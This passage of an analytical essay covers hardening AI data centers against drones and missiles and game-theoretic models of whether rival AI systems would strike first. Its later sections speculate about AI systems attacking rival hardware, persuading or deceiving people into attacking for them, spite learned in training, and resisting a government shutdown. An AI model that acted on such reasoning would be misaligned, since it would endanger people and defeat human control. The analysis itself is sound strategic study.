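| K2 | Systems important to a region or an industry | Four hours or more |
| K3 | One company's business | No wider consequences for the state |

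The outage times come from Heins (2026), *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) reports that the recommendations apply to planned, unfinished and working sites, whoever owns them. The ministry recommends that existing sites combine stronger structures with electronic warfare and other defenses against drones. It also wants a coordination center through which operators can reach the emergency services, the police and the military.

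Operators have started putting up nets, and The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) says the new measures could raise their prices by as much as 10%, which would be good value if the measures worked. People in the industry told Kommersant that they generally would, but it is too early to tell. Russia has tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens at various facilities. Ukraine has been attacking Russian oil facilities for years, and many such defenses can't guarantee safety from explosions or debris, according to a document leaked from the oil company Rosneft.

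Nets can be worth installing even if they do not stop every drone. If a net stops half of the drones that reach it, an attacker needs twice as many to do the same damage. An attacker with only three drones may then achieve nothing, but one with thousands can send more.

Keeping spare equipment at another site is the only cheap measure that helps against every kind of attacker. It shortens the outage after an attack, though it doesn't stop a missile.

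### Hiding a large site

The Russian ministry also wants camouflage. Camouflage might confuse a drone that finds its target by camera, but the building does not move, and an attacker has usually had years to note its location.

Outsiders can learn a lot about a large data center without spy satellites. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) estimates that a data center under construction in Norway will have 92 megawatts for its computers by the end of 2026 and the computing capacity of 265,000 H100 chips, at a cost of $3.5 billion. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model of the site's cooling equipment, company statements and press reports.

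Decoys are expensive because a convincing one has to give off heat. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the price at the Norwegian site, an owner would spend $440 million a year on electricity to imitate a one-gigawatt campus. The expense might be worthwhile against an enemy with a dozen long-range missiles, but an enemy with cheap drones could attack both the campus and the decoy.

States protect nuclear missiles by putting them in concrete silos or by moving them around. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is undermining both methods. They calculate that an American land-based missile had about a 54% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74% chance by 2017. For missiles launched from submarines, the chance rose from 9% to 80%. Better sensors on satellites, aircraft and drones can also watch more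 places more of the time, which makes mobile launchers harder to hide.

The argument about accuracy applies even more strongly to data centers, which are far weaker than silos. A conventional warhead has to land much closer than a nuclear one, but modern missiles are often accurate enough. Concrete walls, though useful against debris, are therefore a poor defense against a major power.

Critics have a better case on hiding. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition flew more than a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile missile launchers without confirming that it had destroyed any. Lieber and Press reply that sensors have improved enormously since then. Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will also improve deception, so a hider may be able to flood the seeker with false signals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy*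 (2025) that AI might find every hidden mobile launcher, or might create a "fog of war machine" that conceals a state's intentions and capabilities.

This dispute matters mainly for the small parts of a dispersed system, because nobody can hide a one-gigawatt campus from a state with satellites. A group of 72 chips uses about as much electricity as a large supermarket and fits in an ordinary building. Finding thousands of these groups among millions of buildings would be at least as hard as finding the launchers in Iraq, unless an insider revealed their locations.

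### The price of shooting down drones

The next option is active defense, which means intercepting or disabling weapons before they arrive. Its cost is easiest to judge by the cost-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's cost divided by the defender's. A ratio above 1 means the attacker spends more than the defender.

The attacker's cost per hit is the price of one drone divided by the fraction of drones that get through. A long-range attack drone costs about $35,000, roughly the price of the American LUCAS, which is modeled on Iran's Shahed.

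| Share intercepted | Drones needed per hit | Attacker's cost per hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | $35,000 |
| 80% | 5 | $175,000 |
| 90% | 10 | $350,000 |
| 99% | 100 | $3.5 million |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | $35 million |

The cost of air defense depends on the interceptor. A modern Patriot missile costs about $4 million. If stopping each drone takes one missile, the defender spends $114 for every dollar the attacker spends. Ukraine has developed small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Suppose one costs $3,000 and has a 70% chance of hitting, and the defender launches a second if the first misses. This stops 91% of the attacking drones at an average cost of $3,900 per attacking drone. The attacker then spends $9 for every dollar the defender spends, which improves the ratio for the defender by a factor of about a thousand compared with the Patriot.

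The drones that get through still do damage. Out of 100 drones, nine would reach the site. If each did $5 million in damage, the defender would lose $45 million to an attack that cost $3.5 million. At a site this valuable, the defender has to stop about 99.4% of the drones for the ratio to reach 1.

More attempts could achieve that. With up to five tries at each drone, only 0.24% get through, and the average cost of interceptors rises to only $4,300 per drone because the first or second interceptor stops most of them. On these figures, including damage from the drones that get through, the defender would lose about $16,000 per drone, less than the $35,000 the attacker spends on it.

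This depends on the defender having time for five tries and on the misses being independent. Neither is likely if hundreds of drones arrive together or if the attacker has found a way to evade that type of interceptor. Russia has begun using jet-powered drones, which are harder to catch. The calculation also leaves out radar, crews and training, which an owner with fifty sites would need at each one.

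Reported interception rates vary. Ukraine's air force has commonly claimed to stop 80% to 90% of the drones in large Russian raids, including those it jams. Israel reported stopping about 99% of the roughly 1,000 drones that Iran launched in June 2025, which had to fly for hours over countries where Israeli and American aircraft could shoot at them. Governments have reasons to exaggerate such figures, but the difference between Ukraine and Israel is large, and the long flight from Iran would help explain it. Defenders have more time to protect a data center far from enemy territory, unless the enemy launches from nearby, as Ukraine did when it smuggled drones into Russia in trucks.

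### Missiles and the shortage of interceptors

Interceptor drones are too slow to catch a ballistic missile. The defender needs Patriot missiles or something more expensive, and usually fires two at each incoming missile in case one misses. At $8 million per missile stopped, this may cost several times what the attacker paid, but it is worth it if the missile would otherwise have done $500 million in damage to a data center.

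The harder problem is the supply of interceptors. In 2025 the manufacturer delivered about 620 of the newest Patriot missiles for the US and all its allies, enough to fire two at each of 310 incoming missiles. A planned expansion to 2,000 a year will take several years. According to press reports, the US used 100 to 150 interceptors from THAAD, a longer-range defense system, to protect Israel during twelve days of war in June 2025. That was perhaps a quarter of its stock. When interceptors run short, a government has to choose which cities, air bases and data centers to defend, and an AI company can't count on its data centers coming first.

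In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (2026), the former State Department official Natalie Balents says that the US has not yet fully applied the thinking behind Golden Dome, its planned missile defense, to AI data centers. Balents considers doing so the logical next step. Air defense around a country may not be enough to protect a particular building. Iranian drones reached Amazon's data centers in the UAE even though the country had some of the best air defenses in the region.

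Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend a data center on the surface from hypersonic missiles. That may be too strong for a single missile, since Ukraine says its Patriots have shot down several Russian Kinzhals, which Russia calls hypersonic, but it is about right for a salvo. In June 2025, Israel reported an 86% success rate against Iranian ballistic missiles. At that rate, the chance of stopping every missile is 22% for a salvo of ten and 5% for a salvo of twenty. These odds would be acceptable to a defender who can tolerate a few hits, but not to the owner of one irreplaceable campus.

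### What it costs to go underground

An owner who can't stop missiles could build the data center underground, where rock would help shield it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this is practical for the largest projects. They estimate that building underground can take three to five times as long as building on the surface, which adds several years, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. Enlarging the site later would be extremely difficult, and a rival would have years to sabotage it during construction.

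Russian estimates of the cost of underground and underwater data centers differ widely. A consultant quoted by Vedomosti expects a buried data center to cost 30% to 40% more than a comparable one on the surface, because of the mining work, waterproofing and ventilation. According to Lenta.ru, the analyst Eldar Murtazin said that data centers in caves or under water would cost several times as much as ordinary ones.

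Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt training run put the buildings at about $90 billion and the chips and racks at $150 billion. Burial raises only the cost of the buildings, so the totals would be:

| Location | One gigawatt | 10 gigawatts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the surface | $24 billion | $240 billion |
| Underground, buildings cost 30% to 40% more | About $27 billion | About $270 billion |
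| Underground, buildings cost three times as much | $42 billion | $420 billion |

"Several hundred billion dollars" is therefore a reasonable figure for a very large project, but most of it pays for things the owner would have bought anyway. Even under the pessimistic estimate, protecting a one-gigawatt data center adds $18 billion, a twelfth of what Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026.

Time is the more serious obstacle. A campus that takes two years to build on the surface would take six to ten underground. An owner with a six-month lead would lose it by waiting the extra four to eight years. However, the owner could keep working on the surface while digging, and treat the underground site as insurance for later. Using old mines and bunkers also shortens the work considerably.

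### An AI data center in a Norwegian mine

A large data center can be built underground where a cavern already exists, as at the Lefdal mine on Norway's west coast. Its operator, Lefdal Mine Data Centers, offers 80 megawatts of power and says it can build a customer's data hall in 9 to 16 months. Business Norway's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* lists 120,000 square meters of underground space. The operator has put its transformers inside the mountain, partly to protect them from drones, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* reports plans for another 80 megawatts within two to three years.

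Eighty megawatts is more than the capacity of Russia's largest data center, a 63-megawatt site that Ukraine attacked in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Eighty megawatts is also more useful for AI than it sounds, because chips have become so efficient. If the whole mine held equipment like that planned for Microsoft's site in Narvik, it would have the capacity of about 200,000 H100 chips and could do 10^26 operations in about two weeks. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

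An owner could probably train a very capable model underground today. Hendrycks and colleagues are considering a much bigger project, the world's largest supercomputer, and they acknowledge that smaller underground sites are easier to cool. A one-gigawatt campus would need about twelve mines like Lefdal. Without a suitable mine, the owner would have to dig, and Hong Kong's Civil Engineering and Development Department (2025) says that building in rock caverns usually costs more upfront and takes longer than building on the surface.

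### Getting the heat out

Rock provides only a little natural cooling. *Thermal analysis for underground data centres in the tropics* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2018) lists low surrounding temperatures and the absence of heat from the sun among the advantages of an underground site. These help with the few megawatts that an older data center might use, but they make almost no difference to a large AI site, because heat moves through rock very slowly.

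After a time *t*, each square meter of cavern wall absorbs about

*k* × Δ*T* / √(π × *α* × *t*)

where Δ*T* is how much warmer the wall is than the distant rock, *k* is how well the rock conducts heat and *α* is how quickly a change in temperature spreads through it. For typical hard rock and a difference of 20 degrees Celsius, this comes to around 5 watts after a year. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, describes a study of a planned data center cavern 300 meters long and 24 meters high. If that cavern is about 25 meters wide, its walls would absorb roughly 0.16 megawatts, enough for one or two AI racks. The EPFL engineers expect the site to need considerable cooling, and they warn that its heat could warm the surrounding ground.

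Nearly all the heat therefore has to leave in air or water. *Deep Underground Science and Engineering Laboratory* (2011), a design report for a physics laboratory in a former mine in South Dakota, explains that a building on the surface can release heat directly into the atmosphere, but a deep laboratory has to carry all of it out. The design allowed for up to 27 megawatts of electrical equipment underground, which the report found to be by far the largest source of heat.

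Lefdal cools its servers with cold water from a fjord. BeBeez reports that Lefdal has 12 heat exchangers that can remove 90 megawatts of heat in total, and that it can support racks that use 300 kilowatts each. If the water warmed by 10 degrees Celsius, a one-gigawatt site would need about 24 cubic meters of it per second, more than a third of the average flow of the Thames. A site beside a fjord or a large river could get that much water, but most mines could not.

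Other cooling methods also work at tens of megawatts. *Addressing Data Center Cooling Needs* found that cold stored in an underground reservoir could reliably cool a 30-megawatt data center in Houston when combined with dry coolers, which release heat into the outside air. Researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, propose using cold stored this way during peak demand. Both methods still need equipment on the surface, so part of the data center would remain above ground even if the computers were buried.

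### Russia's plans to dig

The Russian ministry recommends putting new K1 sites underground or in bunkers. On October 16, the governor of the Kemerovo region proposed using worked-out open-pit mines, which Heins says offer natural protection from bombardment. A pit has earth walls but no roof, so the owner would need to build one.

Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, has more developed plans and is discussing an underground data center with the mining company Nornickel. Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) says that such a site could withstand drones and "certain missile strikes." A Rostelecom source told Vedomosti that the company would start with a backup site that holds copies of the data, then spread computing over several distant sites, and go underground only for the most serious threats. This order makes sense because copies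 and dispersal protect against more kinds of failure than burial and cost less.

Moving data elsewhere may be cheaper still. About 80% of Russia's data centers are in and around Moscow, by one estimate (cited in Heins), and some companies considered moving data east of the Ural Mountains as early as 2023. In early November 2026, Putin said that Russian companies could now use data centers abroad (Hale, 2026, *Putin says Russian companies can now use foreign data centers*). The Kremlin had spent years keeping data in Russia, so it must have taken the danger very seriously.

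### What depth buys

The best recent evidence on whether depth protects a site comes from the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant, lies under an estimated 80 to 90 meters of rock. Seven US stealth bombers dropped 14 bombs of 30,000 pounds each on Fordow and one other site. Israel had already spent more than a week destroying Iran's air defenses, which gave the US a great advantage.

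In a leaked early assessment, US military intelligence estimated that the strikes had set Iran's program back by only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Inspectors could not establish what had happened to Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The top US general reportedly told senators that some of the tunnels at a third site, Isfahan, were too deep for the bombs to be effective.

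Depth therefore greatly reduces the number of countries that can attack a site, though it doesn't make the site invulnerable. A cheap drone can't damage a hall under 80 meters of rock, and no other country is known to have used a conventional weapon like the one the US dropped. Bombers would also have a much harder time over the US or China than they did over Iran. Shallower sites offer less protection. In 2021, Oracle announced plans for a cloud site 50 meters underground in Israel. That depth would stop the drones and many of the missiles that Israel's enemies have, though perhaps not the bombs that hit Fordow.

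The Fordow enrichment plant is an imperfect comparison because it could run on a modest supply of electricity, while an AI site needs a great deal of power, water and data from outside. An attacker who couldn't reach the chips might still stop them from running by cutting off those supplies. Digging also takes years and is hard to conceal. Western intelligence agencies discovered Fordow while Iran was still building it, and a rival who saw a buried AI project under way might decide to act before it was finished.

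### In orbit and under the sea

Some companies want to put AI chips in space, mainly because sunlight is plentiful there. In late 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 chip, and Google announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Google estimated that running costs could be comparable to those of data centers on Earth once launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram, which might happen in the mid-2030s.

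Cooling is difficult in orbit too, because a satellite can lose heat only by radiation. A flat radiator at 27 degrees Celsius sheds around 830 watts per square meter, counting both sides. A one-gigawatt system would need 1.2 square kilometers of radiators and roughly 3 square kilometers of solar panels, which would probably have to be spread over thousands of satellites.

Chips in orbit are out of reach of saboteurs and ordinary drones, but even amateurs can track satellites and predict where they will be. The US, Russia, China and India have all destroyed their own satellites in tests. Shooting down thousands of small satellites one at a time would be expensive, but a nuclear explosion in space could disable many at once. A US nuclear test in space in 1962 damaged several satellites that were far from the explosion. The owner also can't easily send someone to replace a broken part.

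The sea offers free cooling and better concealment. Microsoft kept 855 servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and they failed only an eighth as often as similar servers on land, but the company later dropped the idea. Chinese companies have commercial sites off Hainan and near Shanghai, and they plan to expand the Shanghai site to 24 megawatts. Water would protect such a site from most drones, but not from a navy. The site would also depend on cables to the shore, and its owner would have to lift it out of the water to repair it. An owner would need more than forty 24-megawatt sites to reach one gigawatt.

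### Which side would better AI help?

Better AI would make little difference to finding large data centers, which is already easy. It could matter more as a drone approaches its target. Ukraine's air defense succeeds partly by jamming the signals that drones use to navigate, and a drone that can recognize its target by itself doesn't need those signals. If this cut the interception rate from 90% to 80%, the attacker's cost per hit would halve.

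Defenders would gain from AI as well. If it raised the success rate of a $3,000 interceptor from 70% to 90%, three tries per drone would stop 99.9% of drones. The attacker would then pay $35 million per hit, which is more than many hits would be worth. AI might also let one operator supervise hundreds of interceptors. Defenders of a fixed site also know where the fighting will happen and can test their system there as often as they like. For drones, better AI probably favors the defender, provided the defender can build enough interceptors.

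An interceptor has only minutes to reach a ballistic missile, which moves very fast, and better software can't make up for having too few interceptors. Hendrycks and colleagues include a missile defense that could stop an enemy's entire retaliation among the weapons that superintelligence might make possible. Such a defense could also protect a state's data centers. But the state would need factories to build it, and until the system was finished, the data centers would be no safer from missiles than they are today.

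## Whether rival AI systems would strike first

Hardening and dispersal limit the damage an attack does. They also affect whether a rival attacks at all, by changing what it expects to gain from striking first. This matters even when both sides want peace, because a side that fears being attacked may attack first.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which asks whether two rational sides that would both rather avoid a war could still frighten each other into one. Schelling's later book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) gives the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Even if the burglar wants to leave quietly and the householder would be glad to let that happen, either might shoot out of fear that the other is about to, or that the other is afraid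 of the same thing.

### When waiting becomes too dangerous

Two AI systems, or their owners, face a similar choice if each can cripple the other's data centers. Let *v* be the value to one side of continued peace, *s* the value of striking first, *r* the value of being struck first, and *q* the chance that the rival will strike. Waiting is then worth

(1 − *q*) × *v* + *q* × *r*

on average. Striking is worth *s*, assuming the strike lands before the rival's does. Striking is therefore the better choice if

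*q* > (*v* − *s*) / (*v* − *r*)

Suppose peace is worth 50 points to each side (*v*), striking first is worth 40 (*s*) and being struck first is worth 5 (*r*), on an invented scale where 100 means getting everything the side wants. Neither side would attack if it were sure the other wouldn't, because striking first is worth ten points less than peace. But being struck first is worth 45 points less than peace, so a side does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of being attacked is more than 22%.

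Now suppose both sides have protected reserves of computing power and weapons that give them a second-strike capability. A first strike achieves less and brings heavier retaliation, so *s* falls to 20. Being struck is less disastrous, so *r* rises to 30. The threshold is now 150%, so even a side that was certain of being attacked would do better to wait for the attack than to strike first.

If only one side has protected reserves, the threshold falls in between:

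| | Rival exposed | Rival protected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This side exposed | 22% | 67% |
| This side protected | 50% | Striking never pays |

The most dangerous case is when both sides are exposed. On these numbers, protecting a side's rival does more to remove that side's temptation to strike than protecting the side itself. Schelling reached a similar conclusion using two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy one for them. For the same reason, he thought that an America with no plans to attack should be glad if Soviet missile submarines were impossible to find.

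Protection can have the opposite effect if it mainly shields an attacker from retaliation. If protecting one side while its rival stayed exposed raised that side's *s* from 40 to 48, its threshold for striking first would fall from 50% to 10%.

Equal strength doesn't make a standoff safe either. As Schelling points out, the revolver let either man in a Wild West gunfight kill the other, which gave both a reason to shoot first. Larger forces can be safer than small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. An enemy needs about 200 missiles to cut a force of 200 to 100, but 800 to do the same to a force of 400 and 2,400 for a force of 800. By the same arithmetic, an AI owner who needs ten working sites is much safer with 80 sites than with 20, because an attacker would need 240 weapons instead of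 20.

### Whether suspicion feeds on itself

Schelling found that calculating opponents who know the basic risks don't become more and more afraid of each other's fear until one attacks. In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each side, striking an unprepared rival is worth *h*, being struck while unprepared is worth −*h*, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Both sides know the chance that each will attack irrationally or by mistake. A side attacks if the chance of its rival attacking exceeds 1 − *h*, which is 50% when *h* is 0.5.

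If the risk that each side will attack is below the limit, neither side chooses to attack, and the risk of war stays at its initial level no matter how long each side reasons about what the other is thinking. If the risk that one side will attack is even slightly above the limit, the other attacks in self-defense. The first side knows this and attacks too, so war becomes certain.

Nervous opponents behave differently. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5% plus some fraction *k* of the chance it sees in the other. Both chances settle at

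5% / (1 − *k*)

This is 10% if *k* is 0.5 and 25% if *k* is 0.8. With the payoffs used earlier, 25% is above the threshold for two exposed sides, so even a calm observer would advise attacking. An AI system might be less prone to panic than a general, but developers could also build systems that respond automatically to signs of danger, which would have much the same effect as panic.

Small risks also add up over time. If a rival has a 0.1% chance of attacking on any given day, it has a 31% chance of attacking within a year. Two exposed sides would pass the 22% threshold if they expected their standoff to last longer than about eight months. A calculating side would then attack on the first day, since waiting only adds risk. With protected reserves, no amount of accumulated risk makes a first strike worthwhile.

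### Promises that neither side can rely on

If war leaves both sides worse off, they should be able to agree on something better. Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* identifies two main reasons why rational states might fail to agree. They may hide or exaggerate their strength to get a better deal, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

Fearon illustrates the second problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't punish a broken promise.

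In Fearon's model of states, side A wins a war with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> if it strikes first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if it strikes second. War costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of whatever they are disputing. A peaceful division that neither side wants to break exists only if

*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> < *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

Suppose two rival AI systems, A and B, would each lose the equivalent of 20% of the prize by going to war. If A has a 55% chance of winning no matter who starts, any deal that gives A between 35% and 75% of the prize will hold. If A's chance is 70% when it strikes first and 40% when it strikes second, only deals that give it between 50% and 60% will hold. If those chances are 80% and 30%, no deal will hold. Protected reserves make peace easier by reducing the advantage of striking first.

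Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they didn't conclude that this made war inevitable. They had already lived in peace with the same weapons. He finds it more plausible that the advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other quarrels harder to settle. This is reassuring, but it may be less so for AI, because the technology changes so quickly that rivals would have little experience of living with any particular balance of power.

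Fearon considers preventive war more common. In a preventive war, a declining side attacks because it expects a worse deal later, even if it doesn't expect the rising side to attack. Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year, and having it forever is worth 10 today. The declining side has a 50% chance of winning a war now but only a 10% chance next year, and a war would do it damage worth 2. Fighting now is therefore worth 3 to it. If it waits, it can get at most 1, which is this year's whole prize, because next year it would be too weak to gain from fighting and the rival could take everything. It therefore attacks, although both sides would be better off if the rival could guarantee it 35% of the prize forever, which is worth 3.5. The rival can't guarantee this because nothing would stop it from breaking the promise once it was strong.

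Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars and wars caused by first-strike advantages. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's ideas to the race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before anyone builds it, mostly because the leader can't credibly promise to share power. Cold War history gives some reason to doubt this. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The US did neither, even though it had good reason to expect both rivals to grow stronger.

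### Whether hardening calms a rivalry

MAIM's supporters want the largest AI projects to stay vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses. Each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other, so neither could expect to win a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach similar understandings not to fortify giant data centers, since even a rumor of fortification could suggest that a state was seeking dominance. They also propose inspections, shared off-switches, and placing data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralized even if technology no longer required it.

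The reply is that nuclear rivals became safer by protecting their weapons. The first aim of Schelling's schemes against surprise attack is "the safety of weapons rather than the safety of people." Each side's cities can stay exposed, which gives it a reason not to attack, while submarines and silos protect the missiles needed to retaliate. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fits this reasoning, since it allowed each side to use some of its interceptors to guard a field of missile silos.

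The comparison therefore depends on whether a country needs its data centers to retaliate, as it needs its missiles, or can retaliate without them, as it can without its cities. If its nuclear weapons work without the data centers, it can leave the data centers exposed and still strike back. But if AI directs its air defense, drones or missiles, destroying the data centers could also destroy its ability to strike back, and leaving them exposed would create the kind of standoff that Schelling considered unstable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could also threaten nuclear retaliation by knocking out command systems very quickly.

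Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation but exists to stop a breakaway, in which one state pulls so far ahead that the others are at its mercy. The threshold model can include this danger by lowering the value of waiting. Let *b* be the chance that the rival breaks away and leaves this side with nothing. If the rival isn't expected to strike, waiting is worth

50 × (1 − *b*)

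Hardening a rival's exposed project lowers the value of striking it from 40 to 20, so *b* must exceed 60%, rather than 20%, for an attack to be worthwhile.

These numbers support arguments both for and against hardening. Hardening makes a strike less tempting at any given level of danger, but it also lets a leader push much further toward dominance before its rival would attack. It therefore helps if the main fear is a war that starts by mistake or out of panic. Exposure may be better if the main fear is that one state will end up ruling the others, because it keeps the leader cautious. That works only if the leader knows roughly how far it can go before the rival would attack, and stops short of that point.

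The most dangerous time may be while the project's defenses are being built, because a rival that would tolerate the finished defenses may still have a reason to attack before they are complete. Suppose the rival expects *b* to reach 40% once the project is protected, so waiting is worth 30. Attacking the protected project would be worth only 20, so the rival would leave it alone. But attacking now is worth 40. This risk favors hardening early, before anyone is close to superintelligence, or both sides hardening together under inspection.

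One compromise would protect enough chips to run important defenses but leave the largest training sites exposed, much as the Cold War powers protected their missiles and left their cities exposed. This compromise would be harder to maintain if a reserve big enough for defense could also train a frontier model or run an intelligence recursion. That could be a serious problem, given how little computing power most of 2026's Claude models apparently needed.

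### Rivals that can survive as copies

These models describe gunslingers and states. Nobody has seen two powerful AI systems with conflicting goals threaten each other's hardware, so applying the models to them is speculation, though some parts of it are better supported than others.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives some reason to think the basic problem would carry over. Hammond and colleagues (2025) define conflict as any outcome in which agents whose goals partly overlap miss out on possible gains. They point out that AI could help settle disputes by finding better compromises and monitoring agreements. But the selfish motives behind a dispute would also encourage people to use AI to gain an advantage, so better AI doesn't guarantee more cooperation.

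The clearest difference between an AI system and a gunslinger is that copies of the system's weights can survive an attack. If the system cares only about reaching its goals eventually, an attack may only delay it, which raises *r*. Raising *r* from 5 to 20 lifts the threshold for two exposed sides from 22% to 33%. Surviving copies could also make repeated dealings useful again, because a system that comes back can punish its attacker.

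But the attacker has copies too, so retaliation may deter it less. If this raises *s* to 45, the threshold falls to 17%, which is lower than it was without copies. Wars that do less damage can also be harder to avoid by negotiation. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes a model by Fey and Ramsay in which two sides unsure of each other's strength can always reach a peaceful settlement only if they would lose enough by fighting. A copy also can't retaliate without chips to run on, so copies alone aren't a protected reserve.

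A system's goals could matter even more than its copies. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton warns that training AI systems to outperform their opponents could reward spite, a willingness to accept losses in order to harm a rival. Suppose a system subtracts a fifth of its rival's score from its own. If both sides are exposed, it values peace at 40, striking at 39 and being struck at −3. It would then strike first if it saw more than about a 2% chance of being attacked, down from 22%, so almost any suspicion would trigger an attack. This example is hypothetical, since nobody knows whether training would produce strong spite in powerful systems.

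### Thinking faster than missiles fly

AI systems might decide much faster than governments do, but that would not make missiles or drones fly faster. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time, a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do as much thinking as a person does in 50 hours, and it might recognize a false alarm better than a president who had just been woken up. If it had protected reserves, it could wait to see whether the missile was real.

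Speed is more dangerous when both sides react automatically. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, a case study Hammond and colleagues discuss, automated trading contributed to a plunge in US share prices that mostly reversed within the hour, but a missile strike can't be undone. The effect of speed also depends on where mistakes come from. If each decision carries a 0.1% risk of a mistaken attack, deciding once an hour instead of once a day would bring an exposed rival to the 22% threshold in ten days instead of eight months. Faster decisions don't add to the risk from outside events, such as a faulty satellite.

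Systems may also misread each other when they have no time to talk. Hammond and colleagues had two AI models try to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2. These models shared a goal, so rivals would presumably find it harder to coordinate. However, these were old models playing a simple game, and better ones might learn the other side's customs in advance.

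### Shared suppliers

Rival states usually have separate power stations and armies, but rival AI systems may depend on the same chip factories, power grid or even cloud company. An attack that damages something both need would also hurt the attacker. If that lowers *s* from 40 to 25, the threshold for two exposed sides rises from 22% to 56%.

Shared dependence discourages attacks only on what the rival systems share. A system could still strike its rival's own buildings and leave the grid alone. If chips are scarce, it could have an extra motive to attack, since destroying the rival would leave more chips for everyone else. A system that expects to build its own factories within a few years may become less restrained as the factories near completion, so shared dependence probably protects best while neither side expects to escape it.

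### Who would do the fighting

An AI system can't fire a missile unless someone has given it control of one, and if software can't be hacked, it can't take over an enemy's drones or a power company's machines. It could still use robots, or try to get people to attack for it by persuading, paying or deceiving them. The lack of direct control over weapons is probably the biggest practical obstacle to AI systems starting a war by themselves, but it would shrink as armies handed more weapons to AI.

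People also do most of the repairs. If 10% of a system's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 35% would be left after ten years. A system that needs human technicians, power workers and chip engineers would therefore lose a great deal by starting a war that killed them or turned them against it. Robots that could do all this work would remove that restraint. They would also make a surviving reserve more useful, because it could rebuild itself.

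Every large data center is also inside some country, so rival AI systems, unlike Fearon's gunslingers, operate under governments that can respond to an attack. If both systems are in the same country, its government can shut down a system that prepares an attack, punish that system's owner and enforce agreements between the two. If they are in different countries, an attack by one system would look like an attack by its host country, and the victim's government might respond with its whole army.

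The threat of a government shutdown could also make a first strike more likely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people either trust a powerful AI system or try to shut it down, while the system either cooperates or fights. When the system gains from a confrontation, the only stable outcome is conflict. The game has only one AI system, so extending it to rivals is guesswork, but two effects seem likely. A system that armed itself against its rival would give people more reason to shut it down. And a system that expected to be shut down soon would have less to gain from waiting, so it would be more willing to attack.

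In the near future, governments will most likely be the ones deciding whether to bomb data centers, perhaps on an AI system's advice, so lessons from how states behave apply fairly directly. Those lessons become less reliable as AI systems gain control of weapons and can operate without human help.

### Promises written in code

AI systems might be able to solve the commitment problem in a way that states can't. Clifton discusses "program games," in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz devised one that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise refuses. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program. A system might similarly show its rival that it will never strike first and will always retaliate.

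AI systems could also inspect copies of each other or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, as Clifton suggests. Two rivals that trusted the same simulation of a war could divide what they were contesting according to its result instead of fighting. Such commitments could also help avert preventive war. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), people bargain with an AI system that is growing stronger and whose development they can halt. If the system can commit in advance to the share people will get later, they halt it only when halting is efficient.

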